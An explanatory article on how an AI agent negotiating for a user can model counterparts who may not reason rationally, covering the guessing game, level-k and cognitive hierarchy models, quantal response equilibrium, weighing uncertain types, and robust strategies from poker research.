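# How an AI agent should act when it is unsure whether its counterparts reason rationally

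## Games, best responses and the assumption of rationality

When an AI agent bargains, trades or coordinates for a person, its results depend partly on the choices of its counterpart, who may be a person or another AI system. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Its standard advice assumes that everyone involved reasons well and expects everyone else to do the same. Many counterparts don't fit this assumption, and an agent usually can't tell in advance which ones.

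Suppose an agent is selling its user's bicycle. A dealer has offered $200, so the user gains from any price above that. Similar bicycles sell for around $300, and the agent is asking $260. A stranger replies with a final offer of $220. The agent has only this short message to go on, and the stranger could be a careful negotiator who has guessed that the seller is in a hurry, a confused person who has not looked at any other listing, or an AI agent following a script.

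Researchers have begun to build tests for this problem. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, gives each simulated counterpart a private limit price, an urgency level and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), which the agent has to infer from prices and messages. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents that bargain for their users, some counterparts call an offer final but yield after two firm refusals.

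### The basic terms

A game is any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of all the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that a description of a game must include at least the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in each outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, and it need not be an amount of money.

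A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to move. "Ask $260, refuse the first offer the buyer calls final, accept the second if it is above $230" is the beginning of a strategy for the bicycle sale. A mixed strategy includes deliberate chance, as when a tax inspector audits at random.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one believes others will do. If the agent accepts the $220 offer, its user ends up $20 ahead of the dealer's price. If it holds out for $260, the user ends up $60 ahead if the stranger gives way and no better off if the stranger leaves. The best response therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks the stranger is to give way. Holding out is best if the agent puts the chance above one in three (a third of $60 is $20), and accepting is best if it puts the chance lower.

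In the narrow sense used here, a rational player always plays a best response to their own beliefs. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The dominated strategy is then never a best response, so a rational player never uses it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 4 rather than 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 by defecting against a defector. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, even though two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

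A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player would want to reconsider mutual defection. They also explain that equilibrium makes sense as advice because, if an adviser gives every player a strategy and the set is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore the adviser while the rest comply. This argument assumes that everybody is advised, but an agent advises only its user, and the other players may be following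 no advice at all.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Under common knowledge of rationality, everyone knows in this way that everyone is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969.

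This assumption guarantees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that players use only strategies that survive repeated deletion. Each round deletes every strictly dominated strategy from the game left by the previous round, until there are none left to delete. The assumption does not generally guarantee a Nash equilibrium, which also requires players to have correct beliefs about what the others will choose. Two friends who have agreed to meet at a station with two exits can both be rational, and know this of each other, and still wait at different exits, because each exit is a best response to some belief about where the other will wait.

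### The guessing game

The guessing game, also called the beauty contest, shows how much game-theoretic predictions depend on common knowledge of rationality. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' numbers. Whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins a fixed prize, which is split if there is a tie. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) made the game a standard tool for studying how far ahead people think.

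The average cannot exceed 100, so the target, which is two thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7. A player therefore loses nothing by ruling out every number above 66.7. If she believes that the other players are rational too, she expects them to rule out the same numbers. The average then cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4, so she also rules out everything above 44.4. Each further round multiplies the ceiling by two thirds and requires one more level of belief about the other players' rationality.

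| Round of deletion | What the player has to assume | Highest number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is rational | 66.7 |
| 2 | The others are rational as well | 44.4 |
| 3 | The others also believe that everyone is rational | 29.6 |
| 4 | One more layer of the same | 19.8 |
| 12 | Eleven layers in all | 0.8 |

If the players' rationality is common knowledge, the reasoning can be repeated without limit, and only 0 remains. It is also the only Nash equilibrium. Nagel gives a short proof. Suppose somebody names a positive number in equilibrium, and let k be the highest number named. Two thirds of the average is below k, so whoever named k could improve their chances by going lower, which means k was not a best response.

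The deletion uses weak dominance, meaning that 66.7 never does worse than 80 and sometimes does better, though often both lose. The result also depends on players being able to name fractions. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, show that the familiar classroom argument goes wrong when players must name whole numbers. Their formula implies that with four or more players both 0 and 1 survive, because if everyone else says 1, the target is about two thirds and no answer does better than 1.

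A player who names 0 in a real group usually loses. If nine other people name numbers that average 30 and an agent names 0, the average of all ten is 27 and the target, two-thirds of that average, is 18. Anyone who named a number above 0 and below 36 beats the agent, which would have had to name about 19 to hit the target exactly. The agent's logic was valid, but it assumed that all the players were rational, believed each other to be rational, believed that the others believed this, and so on without end. The other nine did not share those beliefs.

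Even if every player reasons flawlessly, the best response is again a number above 0 when enough of them suspect that the others do not. So when a counterpart names 20, the agent learns very little about how clever that counterpart is, because the number may reflect either how far the counterpart can reason or how far it thinks the others will.

### Five reasons a counterpart may look irrational

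In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) objected to ranking decision-makers on a single scale from rational to irrational. Rationality, he wrote, is "a collection of attributes", and people can depart from it through inconsistent values, faulty calculation, lost messages or chance. How a counterpart departs from rationality matters more to an agent than how far, because it determines what the agent should do next. The stranger's offer of $220 for a $300 bicycle has at least five possible explanations.

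The buyer may have stopped reasoning early. Someone who thinks "sellers always ask too much, so I'll go low" has reasoned one step, without considering how the seller will interpret a low bid or whether other buyers are waiting. The agent should estimate how many steps such a counterpart reasons and respond to that. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make this estimate precise. Reasoning many steps beyond the counterpart is a mistake, as it was for the agent that named 0, and so is sending subtle signals that the buyer will never decode.

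The buyer may also have meant to type $280. The agent can learn little from a random error about what the counterpart will do next, so the sensible response is to ask for confirmation and avoid any plan that would fail if the counterpart made one mistake. In quantal response models, players make an error less often the more they would lose by it, so a slip of $5 is easier to believe than a slip of $500. Holt and Roth point out, though, that in some games players' responses to errors and to each other amplify the effect of those errors, which can push behaviour far from what a theory without errors would predict.

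A buyer can also reason correctly from a false premise. If he believes that the bicycle has sat unsold for months, $220 is a shrewd offer. Like the friends at the station, he has the wrong beliefs about the other side, and he needs to see information that corrects them, such as the date of the listing or a link to recent sales. The simulated counterparts in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* partly work this way. They concede more when the agent produces evidence that their programmed policy recognises, like a receipt dated within the return window.

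Evidence about prices won't help if the buyer understands the market and wants something that the agent has not considered. Some people turn down a deal they find unfair even when refusing leaves them with nothing. Some will pay to see the other side lose. Others have only $220 to spend. For any of these buyers, refusing to pay $260 is a best response, and the agent has described the game with the wrong payoffs. The agent should then ask what the buyer cares about and change the terms, either by openly splitting the difference or by taking payment in two parts. If the buyer is acting out of spite, the agent should probably sell to somebody else.

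Finally, the buyer may be pretending to be irrational. Schelling observed that a reputation for losing self-control, or a cultivated inability to understand threats, can be an advantage in a conflict. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) develops this kind of observation into a theory. In its model, a few truly inflexible bargainers demand a fixed share and never accept less. The rest are rational and imitate them. When two bargainers make incompatible demands, each waits for the other to concede, and a pretender who concedes reveals that it is rational.

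An example using their formulas shows what the agent can learn by waiting. Suppose both sides demand 60% of the gains from a deal, each day of delay reduces the deal's value to each side by about 10%, and each side starts with a 5% chance of being truly inflexible. A side that concedes gets 40%, so it loses about 4 points by waiting another day, but gets 20 points more if the other side concedes instead. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side concedes at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a day. At that rate, the probability that a side that has not yet conceded is truly inflexible rises to about 14% after five days and 37% after ten. It reaches 100% after about fifteen days, because by then any side that was only pretending has conceded. An agent that suspects pretence should therefore refuse firmly and wait for as long as it expects to gain more from a concession than it loses from the delay.

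A reply that works on one kind of buyer can fail with another. A link to recent sales may persuade a misinformed buyer, but a pretender already knows the prices. The firm refusal that exposes a pretender will drive away a buyer who really has only $220. On the first day, all five buyers send the same message, so the agent can't tell from it which kind of buyer it is dealing with.

### Two opposite mistakes

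An agent that guesses wrong about its counterpart can err by assuming too much rationality or too little.

An agent can make the mistake of assuming that its counterpart is more rational than it is. For example, a driver with the right of way may pull into a junction, certain that the other driver will brake because a crash would hurt them both equally. But the other driver is looking at a phone. A player who names 0 in the guessing game makes the same mistake. The mistake is less obvious when an agent reads strategy into noise. A selling agent may accept $220 because it takes the offer as an expert buyer's considered judgment, when the buyer had mistyped and would have paid $280.

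An agent makes the opposite mistake, assuming too little rationality, when it treats an unusual offer as foolish without asking what the other side might know. For example, a shopper might find a used car at well below the usual price, decide that the owner doesn't know what it is worth, and buy it at once, when in fact the owner knew that the gearbox was failing. An agent that assumes too little may also drop its guard. If the selling agent decides that the stranger is merely confused, it might explain that it cannot go below $200. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, when an agent reveals the worst price its user would accept, the counterpart offers exactly that price and holds to it.

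Guarding against one of these mistakes often makes the other more likely, so an agent cannot be trusting or suspicious in every case. It has to compare the harm each mistake would do. At the junction, stopping for a driver who would have braked anyway wastes a few seconds, while failing to stop for one who wouldn't may kill somebody. With the bicycle, the losses are closer in size. Accepting $220 from a buyer who would have given way costs the user $40, and refusing a buyer who meant it costs $20.

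## Three models of imperfect reasoning

The selling agent needs to know how likely the buyer is to give way before it can weigh a possible loss of $40 against a possible loss of $20. A Nash equilibrium gives one prediction, but it assumes that players choose best responses and hold correct beliefs about each other. The three main models of imperfect reasoning each relax one of these assumptions. In the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players respond perfectly to mistaken beliefs. In quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how others tend to choose, but they all make errors in their own choices.

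### Level-k

The level-k model starts from a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking about anybody else. A level-1 player assumes all the others are level-0 and plays a best response. A level-2 player assumes all the others are level-1, and so on.

In the two-thirds guessing game, level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In Nagel's general formula for a game with any fraction p, a player who reasons k steps guesses 50 × p^k.

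These numbers are lower than the upper limits that repeated deletion produces (66.7, 44.4, 29.6) because deletion starts from the highest possible number, 100, while level-k reasoning starts from the level-0 average. A level-1 player guesses that average and multiplies it once, without deleting anything.

The formula ignores the effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of ten, a level-1 player who accounted for this effect would name 32.1 rather than 33.3, though Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to do so. The formula fails with only two players, because two thirds of their average is always closer to the lower number, so the best answer is 0 whatever the other player does.

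The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the same idea for games in which each player chooses among three actions. Nagel reports that Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, found people who reasoned one step, people who reasoned two, and people who played the Nash equilibrium. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, set out five types of imperfect reasoner. Here and below, a type is one hypothesis about how a counterpart chooses. The five types differ in what the player believes about other players and in how reliably the player finds the best action given those beliefs.

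### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in the level-k model is convinced that everybody else is level-2, which is a strange belief for a careful reasoner to hold. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced it with a mixture. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level-k player believes that the share at level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

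for every level below k, and zero for level k and above. Players at every level thus know the relative numbers of those who think less than they do, and wrongly assume that nobody thinks as much. Camerer and colleagues defend this by pointing to evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

They model the true shares with a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, whose only parameter, τ (tau), is the average level. The shares shrink quickly at high levels, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory. They suggest a default τ of 1.5, which makes about 22% of players level-0, 33% level-1, 25% level-2, 13% level-3 and 7% higher.

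A level-2 player takes only the first two groups into account. Their shares, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 40% level-0 and 60% level-1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she names two-thirds of that, 26.7. Repeating the calculation for higher levels gives the last column of this table.

| Player's level | Number named, level-k | Number named, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
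| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| Two thirds of the actual average | 20.2 | 22.3 |

The bottom row assumes a large group whose levels follow the Poisson shares above. In the level-k column, players above level 2 overshoot the target, and they miss by more at each higher level. In the cognitive hierarchy column, each extra step brings a player's beliefs closer to the truth, and a level-5 player almost hits the target. Each step also matters less than the one before, so an agent facing such a group would gain little from working out whether a counterpart is level-4 or level-5.

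The two models differ more sharply when players want to avoid doing what others do. Suppose that a market has room for 30% of the players, and that each wants to enter only if there is room. Level-0 players enter half the time, so a level-1 player expects the market to be too full and stays out. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects nobody to enter, so she enters, and she would do the same if there were room for only 10%. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she expects the 40% who are level-0 to enter half the time and the rest to stay out, so she expects 20% of players to enter. She therefore enters a market with room for 30% and stays out of one with room for 10%. Camerer and colleagues count this in their model's favour, because real entry rises smoothly with the size of the market, while level-k predictions alternate between entering and staying out from one level to the next.

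*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, September 2026) treats level-k and cognitive hierarchy as the two ends of one scale. Its model builds on the observation that people rarely see all their rivals. For example, a seller sees a dashboard of comparable listings, and a contestant sees the part of the leaderboard around her own name. The model assumes that a level-k player sees a level-h player with a weight of p^(k−h), where p ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how open the view is. Her belief in each lower level is then proportional to p^(k−h) × f(h). If p is 1, she sees all lower levels equally well, as in cognitive hierarchy. As p approaches 0, she sees only the level just below her own, as in level-k.

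With τ at 1.5 and p at 0.5, a level-2 player believes that 25% of the others are level-0 and 75% are level-1, so she names 25. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a restricted view has the same effect on beliefs as replacing τ with τ/p, so she would hold the same beliefs if she had a full view of a population whose average level was 3. From level 2 up, a restricted view makes players rate the others as more sophisticated than a full view would, and the deepest thinkers can do worse than moderate ones. In the same example, two thirds of the actual average is 21.6, and a level-3 player, who names 20.6, comes closer to it than a level-5 player, who names 17.0.

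The evidence for this mechanism so far comes from simulations, in which players saw only a noisy leaderboard. If the mechanism holds for people, two equally able counterparts could play differently because one's platform shows more of the field than the other's.

### The choice of level-0

Every prediction in both models depends on how level-0 players behave, but neither model explains that behaviour. Camerer and colleagues have these players choose uniformly at random, which they call "a placeholder assumption". Nagel starts from 50, which she interprets as either the average of random choices or a number that stands out. Both interpretations give the same starting point in the guessing game, but they can give different ones in other games.

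When two friends have to meet at a station with two exits, the model's prediction depends on what it assumes about a level-0 friend, who doesn't think. If a level-0 friend picks an exit at random, friends at higher levels have no reason to prefer either one, and the model predicts a coin toss. If a level-0 friend heads for the bigger exit because it stands out, friends at every higher level do the same, and the model predicts that exit with certainty.

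The choice of level-0 also affects what an agent infers from behaviour. A player who names 22 is level-2 if level-0 players average 50, but level-1 if they average 33. An analyst who can choose a new level-0 for every game can explain many results after seeing them.

Nagel tested her starting point by changing the fraction to 4/3. Reasoning that starts from 100 then stays at 100, because no higher number is available, while reasoning that starts from 50 goes to 66.7 and then 88.9. Players' choices clustered around the steps counted from 50. In later rounds, when players had seen earlier results, she moved the starting point to the previous round's average. This suggests that an agent can take level-0 from whatever the counterpart has most recently seen, such as the asking price in a sale, and settle on it before looking at the counterpart's move. But the test supports 50 only for the guessing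 game, and it doesn't show what starting point to use in a negotiation that opens with a paragraph of text.

### Quantal response

In the models so far, players at level 1 and above always choose the option with the higher payoff, even when the choice is between 5 and 4. Psychologists had long known that perception is less reliable. People asked which of two lights is brighter are rarely wrong when the difference is large, but are close to guessing when it is tiny. Quantal response models apply this pattern to payoffs. A player acts as if she adds a random disturbance to the payoff of each option and then picks the highest total.

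One common assumption about the disturbances leads to the logit formula. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / [sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over all available actions b]

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, and λ (lambda) sets how sharply choices follow payoffs. With payoffs of 5 and 4 and a lambda of 1, the player takes the better option 73% of the time. This rises to 95% with a lambda of 3. With a lambda of 0 she chooses at random, and as lambda grows without limit her choices approach a best response.

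The disturbance can represent a mistake, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that it can also represent envy, altruism or an attitude to risk that the modeller has left out. A buyer who mistypes and a buyer who resents the price both count as noise. An agent can therefore learn from a well-fitting lambda how predictable a counterpart is, but not why.

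Lambda also has units. It multiplies a payoff, and the product has to be a pure number, so if payoffs are in dollars, lambda is "per dollar". If all the payoffs double, from 5 and 4 to 10 and 8, and a player still picks the better option 73% of the time, her lambda falls from 1 to 0.5 even though her behaviour hasn't changed. Similarly, a lambda of 1 per dollar is the same as 0.01 per penny, so we can't tell how rational somebody is if we know only that their lambda is 2. In the bicycle example, a buyer whose lambda is 0.05 per dollar would choose the worse of two options 44% of the time if the mistake cost him $5, 8% of the time if it cost him $50, and almost never if it cost him $500.

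It is an open question whether people become more accurate in this way as the stakes rise. Goeree and colleagues note that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. An older rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its payoff raised to a power. With a power of 4.5, Luce's rule also gives the better option a 73% chance when the payoffs are 5 and 4, and the chance is still 73% when they are 10 and 8. If 100 is added to each of the original payoffs, making them 105 and 104, the chance falls to 51% under Luce's rule but stays at 73% under the logit formula. The logit formula therefore assumes that people notice absolute differences between payoffs, while Luce's rule assumes that they notice relative ones. An agent that learns a counterpart's lambda from small purchases and applies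 it to a house sale is assuming that the counterpart notices absolute differences.

### Errors in equilibrium

The logit formula uses expected payoffs, which in a game depend on what the other players do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, therefore required payoffs and choices to be consistent across players. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player makes errors and correctly allows for the other players' errors. Each player's choice probabilities follow from her expected payoffs, which follow from the other players' actual choice probabilities.

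A version of matching pennies shows what this changes. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 1 if the result is Up and Left or Down and Right, Column wins 1 otherwise, and the loser gets nothing. The Nash equilibrium is for both to toss a coin. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) analyses a variant in which Row's prize for Up and Left is raised from 1 to 9. The economist Jack Ochs had earlier tested this variant on people.

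In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays Up exactly half the time, although most people first think she should now play it more often. Column's prizes haven't changed, so Column is willing to mix only if Row keeps playing 50-50. Only Column's play changes, with Right now played 90% of the time. Up then earns Row 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and Down earns her 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she has no reason to depart from 50-50.

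To find the QRE, let U be the probability that Row plays Up and L the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoff is 9L from Up and 1 − L from Down, a difference of 10L − 1. Column expects 1 − U from Left and U from Right, a difference of 1 − 2U. The logit formula turns these differences into two equations:

U = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10L − 1)))

L = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2U)))

For a lambda of 1, the solution is U = 0.89 and L = 0.31. The table shows how play changes with lambda.

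| Lambda | Row plays Up | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 61% | 90% |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 90% |

When Column makes errors, he plays Left more often than he should, and Row profits by going for the 9. She stops favouring the larger prize only when lambda is 0 and she ignores payoffs altogether, or when Column is so precise that she has nothing to exploit. An agent in Row's position facing a Column with a lambda of 1 would earn about 1.75 a round on average by playing the Nash mixture, and 2.8 by always playing Up.

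Ochs's subjects in Row's position leaned towards the larger prize, but less than the logit equilibrium predicts. Goeree and colleagues attribute the gap to risk aversion, which makes a prize of 9 worth less than nine times as much as a prize of 1.

Lambda is hard to estimate from observed play. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for the version of this game with a prize of 4, converting the payoffs into 1982 cents as they had done. The estimates for three successive blocks of rounds were 1.85, 1.57 and 3.31. For a short final block, one standard method gave a lambda so large that it amounted to Nash equilibrium, and another gave 0, which is random choice. Both sides had leaned towards their worse option in those rounds, which no positive lambda can produce. Turocy also simulated players whose true lambda was 1.5, and estimates from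 50 rounds of play ranged from 0 to 5.2. An agent that has watched a counterpart make a dozen choices should treat any single value of lambda as a rough guess.

### Can QRE be wrong?

QRE fits many experiments well, but this may not prove much. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the modeller may choose the distribution of the disturbances, QRE can match any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, so long as every action has some chance of being played. This remains true if the disturbances must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. The theory rules out some patterns of behaviour only when the modeller imposes both conditions.

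An example from the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues shows how easily one can choose errors to fit the observed choices. Suppose option A pays 1 and option B pays 2, but a player chooses A 90% of the time. To fit this, one can leave B undisturbed and give A a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero as the theory requires. A then appears to pay 3 nine times out of ten, so the player chooses it over B exactly that often. With other disturbances, the model would fit just as well if the player chose A 10% or 50% of the time.

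The usual logit version is less flexible, since it uses independent disturbances with one fixed shape and leaves only lambda free. Haile and colleagues accept that this can be a strong restriction when players have three or more actions. In a symmetric game with two actions each, it may rule out very little. They also observe that researchers typically estimate a new lambda for each version of a game, which restores some of the flexibility.

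Regular QRE, the reply from Goeree and colleagues, drops the search for the right disturbances and restricts the choices directly. It has four conditions:

- Every action has some chance of being played.
- Small changes in payoffs never cause jumps in behaviour.
- If one action's expected payoff rises and the rest stay the same, players choose it more often.
- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

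These conditions exclude most outcomes without assuming a logit formula or a value of lambda. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, they require Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Right between 50% and 90% of the time, which leaves one fifth of the possible combinations. They also imply that Row plays Up more often whenever her prize for it rises. Haile and colleagues agree that regular QRE is testable. They recommend testing it across several games, holding the distribution of errors fixed while the payoffs change, because a good fit in one game is weak evidence.

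The theory can fail such tests. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) ran another matching pennies game, in which each player had a safe option and a risky one. If players care only about expected money, the last of the four conditions requires Column to choose the risky option at least half the time. Column players chose it 35% of the time. The model fitted once the payoffs allowed for risk aversion. The amount of risk aversion needed was almost the same in three separate sets of experiments (0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 on the same scale), which would be unlikely if the adjustment were just another one rigged to fit the data.

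The last condition is also the most likely to mislead an agent, because it can fail when a counterpart finds some options much harder to value than others. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a buyer judges the second and third almost exactly but typically misjudges the first by about 3 in either direction. He will take the option worth 1 about a quarter of the time and the option worth 2 almost never. Goeree and colleagues discuss examples of this kind but knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. However, a buyer comparing two new bicycles with an old one of unknown condition might well do so.

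### Combining limited steps with errors

The quantal cognitive hierarchy model covers counterparts that both reason only a few steps and make mistakes. Players form beliefs about lower levels as in the cognitive hierarchy model, but choose by the logit formula instead of playing a best response. The model has two parameters to estimate, τ for depth of reasoning and λ for precision.

In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, a level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random. Up is then worth 4.5 to her and Down 0.5, and with a lambda of 1 she plays Up 98% of the time. A level-1 Column player also expects random play, so his options are worth the same to him and he chooses at random. A level-2 Column player expects 40% of Row players to be level-0 and 60% to be level-1, so he expects Up 79% of the time. In the plain cognitive hierarchy he would always play Right. In the hybrid he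 does so 64% of the time, because his prize is only 1 and he loses little by playing Left.

The hybrid's calculation starts at level-0 and works upwards, so each level needs only the results for the levels below it. QRE requires solving for all the players' probabilities at once, and Turocy puts the practical limit for estimating it by the standard method at games with about 100 strategies in total. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a simulation method that gives approximate answers. An agent that has to reply within seconds may prefer the hybrid for its easier calculation alone.

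Whether the second number is worth adding depends on the game. Camerer and colleagues found that adding errors to their model improved the fit only a little in most of the games they studied. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports experiments designed to separate the two ideas. It finds significant evidence that errors depend on how much they reduce the player's payoff, and evidence in some games that players underestimate each other. It also proves that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a broader QRE model in which players underestimate how closely others respond to payoffs. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, used the hybrid to explain how people play a game in which two firms choose how much to produce and when to commit to it.

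The main practical difference for an agent is how much it should conclude from one odd move. Suppose the agent is playing Row, knows that Column is at level 0, 1 or 2, and starts with a 31% belief in level 2, as the Poisson shares imply. Column then plays Left. In the plain cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player never plays Left, so the agent's belief in level 2 falls to zero and no later move can raise it. In the hybrid, a level-2 player plays Left 36% of the time, so the belief falls only to 24%.

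## Choosing an action when the counterpart's rationality is uncertain

Once an agent has estimated how its counterpart reasons, it has to decide how much to rely on that estimate. Suppose the agent can either take a sure 6 for its user or let the counterpart choose between two options. In the first, the counterpart gets 5 and the agent gets 10. In the second, the counterpart gets 4 and the agent loses 20. A rational counterpart prefers 5 to 4, so an agent that assumes rationality lets it choose and expects 10. The economists Randolph Beard and Richard Beil have tested choices of this kind on people.

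A slip would lower the counterpart's payoff by only 1 but the agent's by 30. If e is the probability of a slip, the agent expects 10(1 − e) − 20e = 10 − 30e, which is more than 6 only if e is below 13.3%. Under the logit formula, a counterpart whose two payoffs differ by 1 slips with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λ)), so λ must be above about 1.87 to keep e below that threshold. A counterpart with a λ of 1 chooses its better option 73% of the time, and an agent that trusted it would earn only 1.9 on average.

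### Weighing the possible types

An agent rarely knows lambda. Suppose it considers two types: a careful one, with a lambda of 2, and a random one, which ignores payoffs. The careful type slips 11.9% of the time, so trusting it earns the agent 6.42 on average. Trusting the random type loses 5 on average. If w is the agent's confidence that it faces the careful type, then letting the counterpart decide is worth

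6.42w − 5(1 − w).

The best response to this weighted mixture of types is to take the sure 6 unless w is above 96.3%. The threshold is so high because, compared with taking the sure 6, the agent gains only 0.42 by trusting the careful type but loses 11 by trusting the random type.

An agent that starts out 80% confident that its counterpart is the careful type can reach the confidence it needs by watching the counterpart make similar decisions. By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the odds that the counterpart is the careful type by the probability that the careful type would make that choice, divided by the probability that the random type would. The careful type makes a good choice 88.1% of the time and the random type 50% of the time, so each good choice multiplies the odds by 1.76. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 and needs 26 to 1, which takes four good choices in a row.

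| Good choices seen | Confidence in the careful type | Expected payoff from letting the counterpart decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 92.5% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 95.6% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 6.1 |

A bad choice multiplies the odds by 0.24, so it cancels two or three good ones.

The earlier decisions must have had similar stakes for the counterpart. A counterpart with a lambda of 1 chooses correctly 95% of the time when its options differ by 3, so a good record in bigger decisions would make it look safer than it is here. The agent also learns nothing about the counterpart while it takes the sure 6, because the counterpart then makes no choice. Letting the counterpart decide as a test lowers the agent's expected payoff by about 1.9 at 80% confidence, and even certainty that the counterpart is careful would add only 0.42 a round. Unless the agent can watch the counterpart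 deal with somebody else, the test is justified only if many rounds remain.

Averaging the types into one can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. An agent that is 95% confident in the careful type and averages the types would get a lambda of 1.9 and, because this is above 1.87, let the counterpart decide. It would earn 5.85 on average, which is less than the sure 6, because the random type lowers the expected payoff by more than its small effect on the average lambda suggests. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) similarly recommend keeping a full probability distribution over an opponent's strategies in poker, because a single best guess is very unlikely to be exactly right.

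The mixture rule earns the most on average if the agent has listed the right types and given them the right weights. It doesn't protect the agent against a type left off the list.

### Planning for the worst case

The maximin action is the one whose worst possible result is best. Here it is the sure 6, since the alternative could end in a loss of 20. An agent that follows this rule needs no model of its counterpart, so no modelling error can hurt it. But it also ignores all evidence about how the counterpart behaves, so it would take the 6 even if the counterpart slipped only once in a million decisions and letting it decide would earn almost 10 on average.

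Such caution sacrifices much less in a two-player zero-sum game, such as two-person poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, as *Student of Games* (2021) explains, a Nash equilibrium strategy also has the best worst-case result, which game theorists call the value of the game. A player who uses it does no worse than the value on average, even against a perfect opponent, and may do better if the opponent makes mistakes. In the sure-6 game, which is not zero-sum, the equilibrium strategy and the strategy with the best worst-case result require opposite choices. In equilibrium the agent lets the counterpart decide, and it loses 20 if the counterpart makes a single mistake.

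*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which each counterpart is rational with a set probability, p, and may do anything otherwise. If the agent assumes that an irrational counterpart will do whatever is worst for the agent, it should let the counterpart decide when 10p − 20(1 − p) is more than 6, which requires p to be above 86.7%.

### Exploiting a model while limiting the damage

Most rules between a best response and maximin come from research on poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) first measured how badly a best response can perform. They built models of seven poker programs from records of the programs' play, computed an approximate best response to each model, and played these responses against all the programs. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses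 750.

The best response to the weakest program won 2,170 a hand against it but lost between 305 and 701 a hand to every other opponent. A strategy close to equilibrium lost to none of them, but it won only 93 a hand from the weakest program. Even small errors in a model of the opponent reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers ran the same algorithm, yet the best response to one won about 30% less against the other than a response made for that other program.

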